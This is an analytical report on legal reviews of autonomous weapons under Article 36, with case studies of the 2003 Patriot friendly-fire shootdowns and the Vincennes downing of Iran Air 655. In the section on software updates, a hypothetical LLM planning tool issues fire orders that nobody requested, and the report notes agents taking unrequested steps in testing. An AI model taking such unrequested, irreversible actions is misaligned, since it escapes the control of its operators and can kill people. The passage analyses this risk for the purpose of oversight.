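An important part of a legal review is checking whether a force can aim the weapon at a specific military objective, because the law prohibits weapons that nobody can aim this way. The textbook example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit a city but not a chosen building. The test is easy to pass because it concerns whether a force can direct the weapon at all, not how often the weapon errs. A munition that correctly picked out radars 95 times in 100 would probably pass, perhaps with conditions on where troops may use it.

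The rule on distinction also protects civilians, not a state's own forces, and very little in the law of armed conflict deals with shooting down a friendly aircraft. If reviewers had noticed that the Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile were broad enough to fit a Royal Air Force Tornado, their legal worry would have been that a civilian aircraft might fit them too. A review might therefore uncover a cause of fratricide, but only while looking for risks to civilians.

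Reviewers next consider whether the weapon's effects can be controlled. Biological agents are the classic example of uncontrollable effects, because an infection can spread from soldiers to anyone. For the munition, the lawyers would check whether it can leave its search area, how long it stays armed, and what it does if it finds no target. The ICRC guide adds severe environmental damage and the broader principles of humanity and public conscience. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* reduces the core of a review to whether the weapon is specifically banned, causes superfluous injury, or is inherently indiscriminate.

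Throughout the review, reviewers judge the weapon by its normal or expected use. They need not foresee every misuse, since a soldier can use a lawful rifle to shoot a prisoner. Singapore's delegate defended this approach at the UN talks, saying that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, according to a second United Nations transcript. Without such a limit, no weapon would pass. But an uncommanded engagement is not part of a weapon's expected use, so reviewers who consider only the intended use could complete the review without considering one.

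### Predictability depends on the engineers

None of these checks deals directly with a system that might act without an order, but that possibility matters to them because it makes the weapon less predictable. If reviewers can't say what a weapon will do in ordinary use, they can't say whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians or whether its effects will stay within limits.

At the Geneva talks, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that other legal rules assume predictability, although it is not a separate rule itself. For example, a commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which is possible only if the effects of the attack are foreseeable. According to a third United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate objected that nobody had made clear what "predictability" and "explainability" mean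 or how states would apply them. The objection may be tactical, but it is fair, because a lawyer who reads that a system is "predictable" learns almost nothing without a number and a description of the tests behind it.

The ICRC guide tells reviewers to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates. For a gun, engineers can supply the spread of shots on a range. For a learned model, reviewers would need to know how often it misidentified objects, in what weather and against which decoys, and how its test images differed from images of the places where troops will use it. For an LLM agent, they would also need to know which commands it can issue and how often in testing it issued one that nobody had requested.

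Lawyers can't produce this evidence themselves and may not notice what is missing from it. If the engineers never tested the munition's model on a civilian weather radar, the test report could include an excellent error rate and no sign of the omission. SIPRI's 2017 study of Article 36 and emerging technologies stressed that testing and technical expertise are weak points in the review process.

*The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, 2023) argues that reviews should cover more law as well. With an ordinary weapon, the reviewer checks the weapon and leaves the rules of targeting to whoever fires it. An autonomous system carries out part of the targeting, so the paper proposes that the reviewer also check whether the system can do that part lawfully. This seems right, although it makes the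 lawyers still more dependent on test data.

Delegates disagree about whether existing law already covers unpredictable systems. *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited. The American delegate opposed the prohibition as unclear and a duplicate of other rules. The ICRC told the group that existing law already requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects. On either view, a wildly unpredictable weapon is unlawful. Systems that almost always behave well are harder to judge, and neither the draft nor the older rules set a numerical limit on how often they may fail.

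### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. The ICRC guide treats an existing weapon as new if a modification alters its function, and the guide also covers changes made to a weapon after it has passed review. The disagreement is over how large a change must be to require a review.

The UN expert group debated which modifications to a weapon should require legal review. Its December 2025 draft called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September 2026 the word had changed to "substantial", which troubled Belgium and Mexico, among others. Britain proposed "material" because lawyers who conduct reviews already use that standard. Russia wanted to delete the clause on modifications because, it argued, legal reviews are ordinarily understood to include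 them. Pakistan replied that the clause matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon, and Ukraine called it a safeguard against misuse.

There is a good practical case for setting a high threshold for reviewing software updates. A software team may release a new version every few weeks, and most versions change a menor repair a map. If each one needed a full review, a handful of lawyers would either skim the files or delay fixes to known faults. But a retrained model may behave differently in any situation, and under a high threshold a programme office could describe the retraining as routine maintenance to avoid a review.

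Both positions have a circular problem. A legal review becomes necessary if the update affects how the system picks targets, but with a learned model, engineers must test the system before anyone can know whether it does. It would be sensible to test after every retraining and send the results to the lawyers whenever the model's behaviour had changed by more than an agreed margin. The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) suits this approach because it treats the management of AI as a task for the system's whole life and not only for its purchase, though it does not replace the Article 36 review.

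No schedule of legal reviews could keep up with a system that goes on learning in the field, because the version that fired would always differ at least slightly from the one the lawyers had reviewed. Under the 2025 UN draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

### Whether a planning tool is a means of warfare

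Article 36 covers an LLM planning tool only if the tool counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare", and the Protocol does not define any of these terms.

On the narrow view, planning software is not a weapon, means or method of warfare under Article 36. A weapon injures people or damages objects. Means of warfare also include the platforms and equipment that forces use to attack, such as a bomber or a launcher. Planning software does no damage until somebody acts on its advice, and armies have never submitted their maps, radios and staff manuals for weapons review. If giving advice were enough, the article would cover nearly all military software.

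Klaudia Klonowska argues for a wider scope of review in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare*, a chapter in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* for 2020. She says reviews should cover decision-support systems because these tools can shape the use of force even though another device delivers it. The phrase "method of warfare" supports this view. If a headquarters moves from finding ten targets a day by hand to approving several hundred from a list, it has arguably changed its method of fighting, even if it uses the same guns and shells.

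The UN group has since given the wider view some unexpected support. Its September 2026 report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) illustrates the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the older wording did not cover the station. Under the new wording, an asset that is not a weapon might count as a component merely because it can feed information into an attack, and Article 36 might then require a review of it. The group's chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. Sari doubts this, though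 it is not clear that the delegates intended the definition to cover such assets.

In another United Nations transcript, the chair also said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. This would settle the case of the planning tool that can send fire missions only because a contractor let it read a launcher's ammunition levels. The tool and launcher together can carry out an attack, so on the chair's reading they are an autonomous weapon system, whatever the contractor intended. Reviewers who considered only the expected use might still examine nothing but the ammunition reports.

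The narrow view is right about most staff software, and reviewing every spreadsheet would waste the time of the few lawyers who do this work. It is much less convincing for a tool whose output largely determines what a weapon hits. A tool that can send orders to the weapon clearly fits that description. A tool whose proposals an officer must approve may also fit it, if the officer has neither the time nor the information to check them. A state can review such tools without conceding that Article 36 requires it to.

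### Whether a malfunction is a legal matter

A shell that falls short and kills civilians is a disaster, but usually not a crime or even a breach of the law, since nobody directed an attack at them. Many military lawyers would say the same about a software fault. The law governs how people decide to use weapons, while engineers deal with weapons that don't work as intended. The 2025 UN draft largely follows this division. It mentions "unintended engagements" only in its part on accountability, where the remedies are understandable displays, guidance and training rather than legal reviews.

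The opposite view has old precedents. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines prohibited torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. A 1996 protocol on mines even sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. A reviewer who checks a mine against that protocol has to treat the mine's reliability as a legal question.

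Still, states negotiated these rules for particular weapons, and no treaty sets a maximum error rate for target recognition. A reviewer can consider errors under the general rule against indiscriminate weapons, but that rule prohibits only weapons that perform very badly.

Learned models also make it harder to say what a malfunction is. A jammed fuze has a broken part, but a model can label an airliner as a missile while every part of the computer works perfectly, because that is the label the model computes from that input. If testers have measured such errors at one in 500, errors at that rate are part of the system's normal performance, and a lawyer judging normal use should consider them. The same applies to an LLM agent that takes an unrequested step in some fraction of its test sessions. The safety argument is stronger for faults that nobody could have expected, such as damage to a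 memory chip.

Treating errors as a legal matter might discourage a programme office from measuring them, because an unrecorded error is easier to call unforeseeable. Reviewers can counter this by refusing to approve a system without error figures.

### The UN talks after the November conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group adopted the September report by consensus after three years of work. The report contains "elements" that a future agreement could use, including a paragraph on legal reviews.

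Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had objected in March that the draft presented its measures as additions to states' legal obligations, although Article 36 already makes reviews compulsory. The final paragraph uses "must". Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, accepted that word on the understanding that each state conducts reviews under its existing obligations. On that reading, the paragraph creates no duty for states not bound by Article 36. Austria welcomed the report but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript of a meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

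That conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The parties agreed to two more years of talks to develop rules, without deciding whether those rules would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the wording changed on the last night, though Løvold belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

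ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block the result in 2028 as well. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare a process outside the convention. A treaty made that way would avoid the veto, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join it. For now, reviewers have Article 36, which is binding on its parties but does not mention software, and the September report, which discusses autonomous systems at length but is not binding.

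### Following one update through a review

Suppose a British headquarters has an LLM planning tool that passes target coordinates to a rocket launcher, and a soldier approves each strike on a screen. The programme office has classed the tool and launcher as one weapon system, and military lawyers have approved it. If the office had classed the tool as staff software, there might have been no Article 36 review.

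The supplier now releases a new version of the model, which it describes as better at reading long reports. Engineers run 2,000 recorded requests through both versions. The old version gives a wrong target location 60 times, and the new one 40 times. The office concludes that the update improves targeting and has no other material impact on it, and sends the lawyers a short note. The lawyers agree that no new review is necessary.

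The totals do not show the lawyers which errors are new. Suppose that only 15 of the 40 errors also occurred with the old model, and that most of the 25 new ones involve villages that share a name with a place nearby. Staff officers who have learned where the old model went wrong will not be looking for these. The lawyers could have found the pattern by asking for a list of answers that changed between versions, but Article 36 does not require them to, and the summary looked reassuring.

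The engineers also counted orders that nobody had requested, and found none. By the rule of three, 2,000 clean trials are compatible with a true rate as high as $3/2000$, or 0.15 per cent. If the headquarters makes 400 requests a day, that could mean

$$400 \times 0.0015 = 0.6$$

unrequested orders a day, or about four a week. The real rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show it. While every order has to pass the soldier's screen, an unrequested one is dangerous mainly if the soldier approves it by mistake.

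Six weeks later, network staff link the tool directly to the launcher's control software to speed up ammunition requests. They don't change the model or the rockets, and nobody thinks of the link as a modification to a weapon. But the link also accepts fire missions, so an order that nobody requested can now reach the launcher without anyone's approval. The lawyers reviewed the original system properly, and each later change looked minor. To catch this, somebody would have to recheck the launcher's list of accepted commands whenever the software or the network changes.

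## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A change that looked minor may have contributed to a death in the Iraq war. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado early on 23 March 2003, local time, commanders introduced a new procedure for their launchers. Ten days later, by one expert's account, an officer gave an order under that procedure without realising that it would fire a missile, and a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

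Between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. British and American investigators disagree about how much to blame the Patriot system, the soldiers' training and the airspace plan, and accounts conflict on some basic facts.

### How a Patriot classifies a track

Two soldiers control a battery's engagements from radar displays in a station on the back of a truck. The computer compares each track's flight profile with stored criteria, takes account of any IFF reply, and shows the result as a symbol, such as one for a friendly aircraft or a particular type of incoming missile. The computer may reclassify an object that changes course, so a jet labelled as a missile because its descent briefly resembled one can later be relabelled as an aircraft. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Dallas television investigation that relied partly on unnamed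 Army sources, describes a tab of extra track data that shows whether an object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

How much the crew does after that depends on the mode. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) uses a ten-level scale of automation to describe such choices. At level five, which matches the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, which roughly matches the automatic mode, the computer goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If two soldiers can't make up their minds, the Patriot therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

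One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects to confuse with a missile. When the Army fielded them in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for soldiers to do every step by hand. In Hawley's view, Patriot's apparent success in that war made the Army complacent.

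In 2003 the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no general air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's signals. The crews who shot down the two jets therefore meant to hit missiles, which is what their displays showed in both cases.

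Such errors weren't new. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high" levels of fratricide in earlier Patriot tests, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, and the problem recurred in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a battery with simulated missiles would have destroyed four F-16s. Then, in the months before the invasion, a battery in Jordan began to track missiles that did not exist. Nobody told certain units in Kuwait, where the same thing happened. Riggs, who was reporting from a Patriot battalion there, saw an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told him that they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice, so the crews went to war knowing that some of the missiles on their screens were false but unable to recognise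 them reliably.

### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the display showed one heading straight at the battery.

Two IFF codes could have identified the Tornado as friendly. The battery sent an encrypted query, called Mode 4, and received no reply. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery could not check because nobody had loaded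 the codes. Mode 1 might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have disabled it too. The board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The battery may have lacked the codes because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The soldiers could talk to their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link giving them the wider air picture. The board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was broken.

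Accounts of the time available differ widely. The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute, and judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, citing the Army's air-defence command, reports that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution. These figures may measure different intervals, because a track could stay on the screen for a minute and still leave only a few seconds between the computer's recommendation and the last moment to act on it. The difference affects how one judges the crew, who could have opened the track data in a minute but barely in ten seconds.

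The soldiers decided to fire. US Central Command found that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Breaking Defense has reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, which would mean the crew had a smaller role in the launch. The British board's account, in which the crew launched the missile, is probably more reliable because the board had witness statements from both countries.

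Several safeguards were missing at once. The Tornado's crew had no warning that their IFF was not working, and the battery had neither Mode 1 codes nor a data link. Nobody had narrowed the criteria for identifying missiles to the weapons Iraq owned. The pilot flew the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had set them without allowing for the locations and range of the Patriot batteries.

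### The F-16

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The battery in Kuwait had mistaken its target for this type of missile.

Much less is known about this event. The pilot had a warning that a radar was tracking the jet and thought it was an enemy radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the Patriot's radar lock as preparation for firing, but it isn't clear what symbol the battery's display showed or whether anyone had queried the F-16's IFF. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the soldiers had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. It gives no source, and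 the mortar fire may have been the HARM. Riggs, who was with the battery when the missile hit, told CBS News that everyone there thought it was a mortar attack.

Pilots had reason to be nervous by then. One F-16 pilot said Patriot radars were "locking us up on a regular basis", according to an article on the website Trench Art that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Some pilots had dropped chaff to confuse the radar, turned hard, and called a radar plane to have it ask the battery to break its lock. Calling the plane was a slow way to tell a battery that it was tracking a friendly aircraft, and it was no help to a pilot who believed the radar was Iraqi.

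Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional investigation of the Patriot's performance in 1991, argued that the Army should have shut the batteries down after the Tornado's loss and kept them off until it understood the fault. That would have protected aircrew but left the troops in Kuwait and Iraq exposed to ballistic missiles, some of which commanders expected to carry chemical warheads.

### The F/A-18

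According to Hawley, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a launcher was back at ready. They wanted a second look at each target. But once someone returned a launcher to ready, the system would carry out whatever engagement the computer had waiting, and the crew did not have to approve the target separately.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported to its command centre that one of them was an Iraqi missile, and operators there also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made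 everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

The batteries' reports deserved less weight than they got, because batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake for the same reason. If two observers each make a certain mistake once in 1,000 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will make it at once one time in a million. In the worst case, two batteries always make the mistake together, so both are wrong once in 1,000 times and the second report adds no information.

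According to Riggs, the symbol was also unusually convincing. It came with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position, and it didn't resemble any false track the soldiers had seen. With seconds left, an officer at the command centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready.

Hawley believes that the officer, the battalion's tactical director, only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources also describe an order that set off an automatic launch. Central Command, however, found that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In the Center for Naval Analyses account cited by Brookings, an operator approved the computer's recommendation. Riggs also learned that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement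 may never be settled. If Hawley is right, the engagement was uncommanded even though a person had just given an order.

It is also unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that operators mistook the jet for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In 2017, Hawley instead wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no object, and that the Patriot missile's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. The two explanations call for different remedies. Tighter criteria would help if the computer misread a jet, but might do nothing about a track with no object behind it. IFF could not have helped with a false track either, because nothing was there to answer a query.

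The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missiles and turned, but they followed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command eventually announced that nobody would face discipline.

Two other decisions from the same days are a useful comparison, although the accounts of both come from Riggs's unnamed sources. About 100 miles to the south, another Patriot crew saw the second F/A-18's symbol change to a ballistic missile on their screen. They had orders to launch but held fire, because they were farther from the front and had time to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw fifteen ballistic missiles on screen at once and had lost contact with its command centre. Its officers had the authority to shoot but chose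 not to, because they no longer trusted the system. Both groups had much the same equipment and training as the crew that fired, but the first had more time to decide and the second was deciding just after White's death.

### What the investigators blamed

The British board examined only the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board's task force considered all three incidents, and Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory tried to explain how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were likely. McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), re-examined the Tornado shootdown using a method devised by the thesis supervisor, Nancy Leveson. The method treats an accident as a failure of control at every level, from the equipment up to the top headquarters. The thesis reinterprets the published British and American findings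 but adds no new evidence.

None of these accounts puts much blame on the soldiers who fired. The British board found that they had followed their rules of engagement and faulted the rules. Hawley argues that they did what the Army had trained and encouraged them to do.

The British, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all fault the machine, though for different reasons. The British objected to missile criteria that were too broad. The Defense Science Board thought the operating concept, which was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley adds that tests had repeatedly shown the computer misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully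 correct the fault, and information about it never reached the people who trained the crews.

Central Command's announcement attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British board listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors, most of them on the ground. The longer list is more helpful because some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, and an air defence needs another way to recognise aircraft whose transponders have failed.

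The British described the crew as fully trained, though in generic threats and not in spotting false alarms. The US Army's board, as Hawley quotes it, considered the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. These findings can both be true if the crew had met a low Army standard. Hawley reports that after 1991 the Army trained its crews less and staffed them with less experienced soldiers, in the mistaken belief that automation reduces the need for skill. Soldiers practised routines until they could perform them quickly, and seldom had to work out whether the screen was wrong.

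McCarthy wants to train crews to judge a track's flight characteristics themselves and override the computer when necessary. Hawley also wants better training but doubts it can achieve that much. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley, after decades of working with the Patriot, thinks people are bad at such work. The southern battery that held fire shows that a crew can catch an error when it has time, but not that a crew could do so in ten seconds.

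The British board and McCarthy give the most attention to the airspace plan. McCarthy traces the problem up the chain of command. The battalion could have told the battery by voice to narrow its missile criteria, but didn't. The land and air headquarters had exchanged liaison officers, but the approach route still took no account of the batteries. Commanders also let a battery operate with Mode 4 as its only means of identifying friendly aircraft, even though these vastly outnumbered enemy aircraft. This point is perhaps the most useful in the thesis, because it explains why one faulty power supply was enough to cause two deaths.

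Hawley had warned of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything. His account needs some caution, because someone who has held a theory for twelve years will tend to see it confirmed. The Defense Science Board had no such history with the question, and it also concluded that the Patriot needed more human control and changes to its training.

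### The 18 per cent fratricide rate

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 study gives the result as a fratricide rate:

$$\frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%$$

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on only 11 engagements. One fewer shootdown would have made the rate 10 per cent, and one more would have made it 25 per cent. If the engagements were independent trials of an unchanging system, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They did not meet that condition, because commanders changed the launcher procedure after the Tornado shootdown.

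CBS News counted 12 engagements, three of them (25 per cent) against friendly planes. The three seem to include the F-16, which the Patriot never fired at.

The rate also covers only the times a Patriot fired, and measures how often the target was friendly. A pilot's risk has to be calculated per sortie (one flight by one aircraft). Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. The Army might prefer the second figure when defending the system, while a critic might prefer the first. Neither is quite enough to decide whether a crew should trust a missile symbol, because both leave out the alarms on which nobody fired.

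### Why most missile alarms could be false

The Defense Science Board pointed out that friendly flights outnumbered the missiles engaged by more than 4,000 to one. A simple example shows what such a ratio does to an alarm. Suppose that the computer correctly labels all nine Iraqi missiles, and wrongly labels one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile. The number of false alarms is then

$$41{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 41$$

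and the share of all missile alarms that are false is

$$\frac{41}{41+9} = \frac{41}{50} = 82\%$$

Therefore, if a computer correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights, only 18 per cent of its missile alarms would be real. (This figure equals the fratricide rate by coincidence.) For even half of the alarms to be real, the computer could mislabel no more than nine sorties in 41,000, or about one in 4,600.

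Suppose the same computer were used in the kind of war engineers designed the automatic mode for, with 100 missiles and only 1,000 friendly sorties. It would produce 100 correct alarms and one false one, so a soldier who trusted every symbol would be right 99 per cent of the time. The Army's instruction to trust the system could therefore be sensible in that war and deadly in Iraq, even with the same computer.

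The 41 false alarms are an illustration based on a made-up error rate of one in 1,000. Some sorties crossed no Patriot radar and others crossed several, and the Defense Science Board estimated that possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriots numbered in the millions. The example also leaves out tracks with no aircraft behind them. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, which would make the real share of false alarms higher. Most of these tracks did not last, and according to CBS News, the computers usually corrected such mistakes without help. The dangerous alarms were those that persisted until someone had to decide, or until a launcher in automatic mode was ready to fire.

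### The record against missiles

The Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. A Defense Science Board task force judged eight of these engagements successful, based on what it called a conservative reading of other sensors, and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine killed anyone or caused damage to coalition forces. The task force called the missile defence "a substantial success", and the U.S. Army claims that it saved thousands of lives.

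Critics had reason to be suspicious. After the 1991 war, the Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scud missiles, then reduced the number to 24, while the congressional investigation found good evidence for four at most. In 2003, Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information compared the 23 Iraqi launches in the Army's own records with nine intercepts, according to *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003). The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* reports that the Army's history did not fully explain why the batteries did not engage several missiles.

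This casts more doubt on the claim of a perfect defence than on the nine intercepts. A battery is not supposed to shoot at a missile that will land in empty desert or the sea. The Iraqi missiles were also easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight, although the Defense Science Board noted that the need to intercept them at high altitude, in case they carried chemical warheads, made them harder to hit. In June 2025, Patriots defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles, and no American or Qatari personnel were hurt, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025).

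The Patriot's success against missiles does not excuse the shootdowns, but a remedy should still leave the system able to stop them. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force required batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give that permission, and Hawley considers that the restriction effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to engage, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them.

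### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18's loss, commanders also barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would work in all types of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence announced in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations. Both measures are inexpensive, and either could have alerted the Tornado's crew to an IFF failure.

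The US Army modified the Patriot's software and set up a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, similar to the combat information center on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. The center was meant to move the decision to fire from two soldiers in a truck to a larger team with a better picture of the airspace. In a 2006 operational test of these changes, Hawley's team found that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers in the test had completed their training events without reaching the required level of skill. Hawley says these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

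By 2017 Hawley reported real progress. The Army had accepted that the Patriot system is sometimes wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions, and taught trainees how to question a classification. But it had not made the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of later software, errors like those of 2003 recurred, especially when events did not follow the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. The Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

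The larger remedy, replacing the Patriot, never happened. The Defense Science Board had expected a new system called MEADS, with radars that covered every direction and better links to other sensors, to replace it by about 2015. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the Pentagon decided not to field MEADS, and American involvement in its development ended in 2013. The Army kept upgrading the Patriot instead. Ukraine lost its first F-16 in August 2024, and Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot it down.

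## Aegis cruisers and other mistaken shootdowns

The Navy's Aegis cruisers have also fired at the wrong aircraft, even though they already had the kind of command team that the Army added to the Patriot after 2003. Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles so that a ship can track many objects at once and, if the crew chooses, fire at them automatically. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computers had recorded the flight correctly. In 2024 another fired on two of the Navy's own jets. In both cases the captain decided to fire, so neither engagement was uncommanded.

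### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar tracks, IFF replies and operators' button presses, so it could compare the system's data with the crew's recollections.

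According to the tapes, the airliner stayed in a commercial air corridor, sent the IFF code that the control tower had assigned to it, and climbed steadily to 13,500 feet. But many of the cruiser's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 diving towards them.

The crew of the Vincennes first misidentified the airliner. Ships were under standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". About three minutes after take-off, an operator on the Vincennes picked up a momentary IFF reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only Mode 3, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The Mode 2 reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had set the equipment to query the area around the airport, and the queried area did not move with the airliner.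 Atmospheric conditions that day could also carry signals unusually far. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label in the computer.

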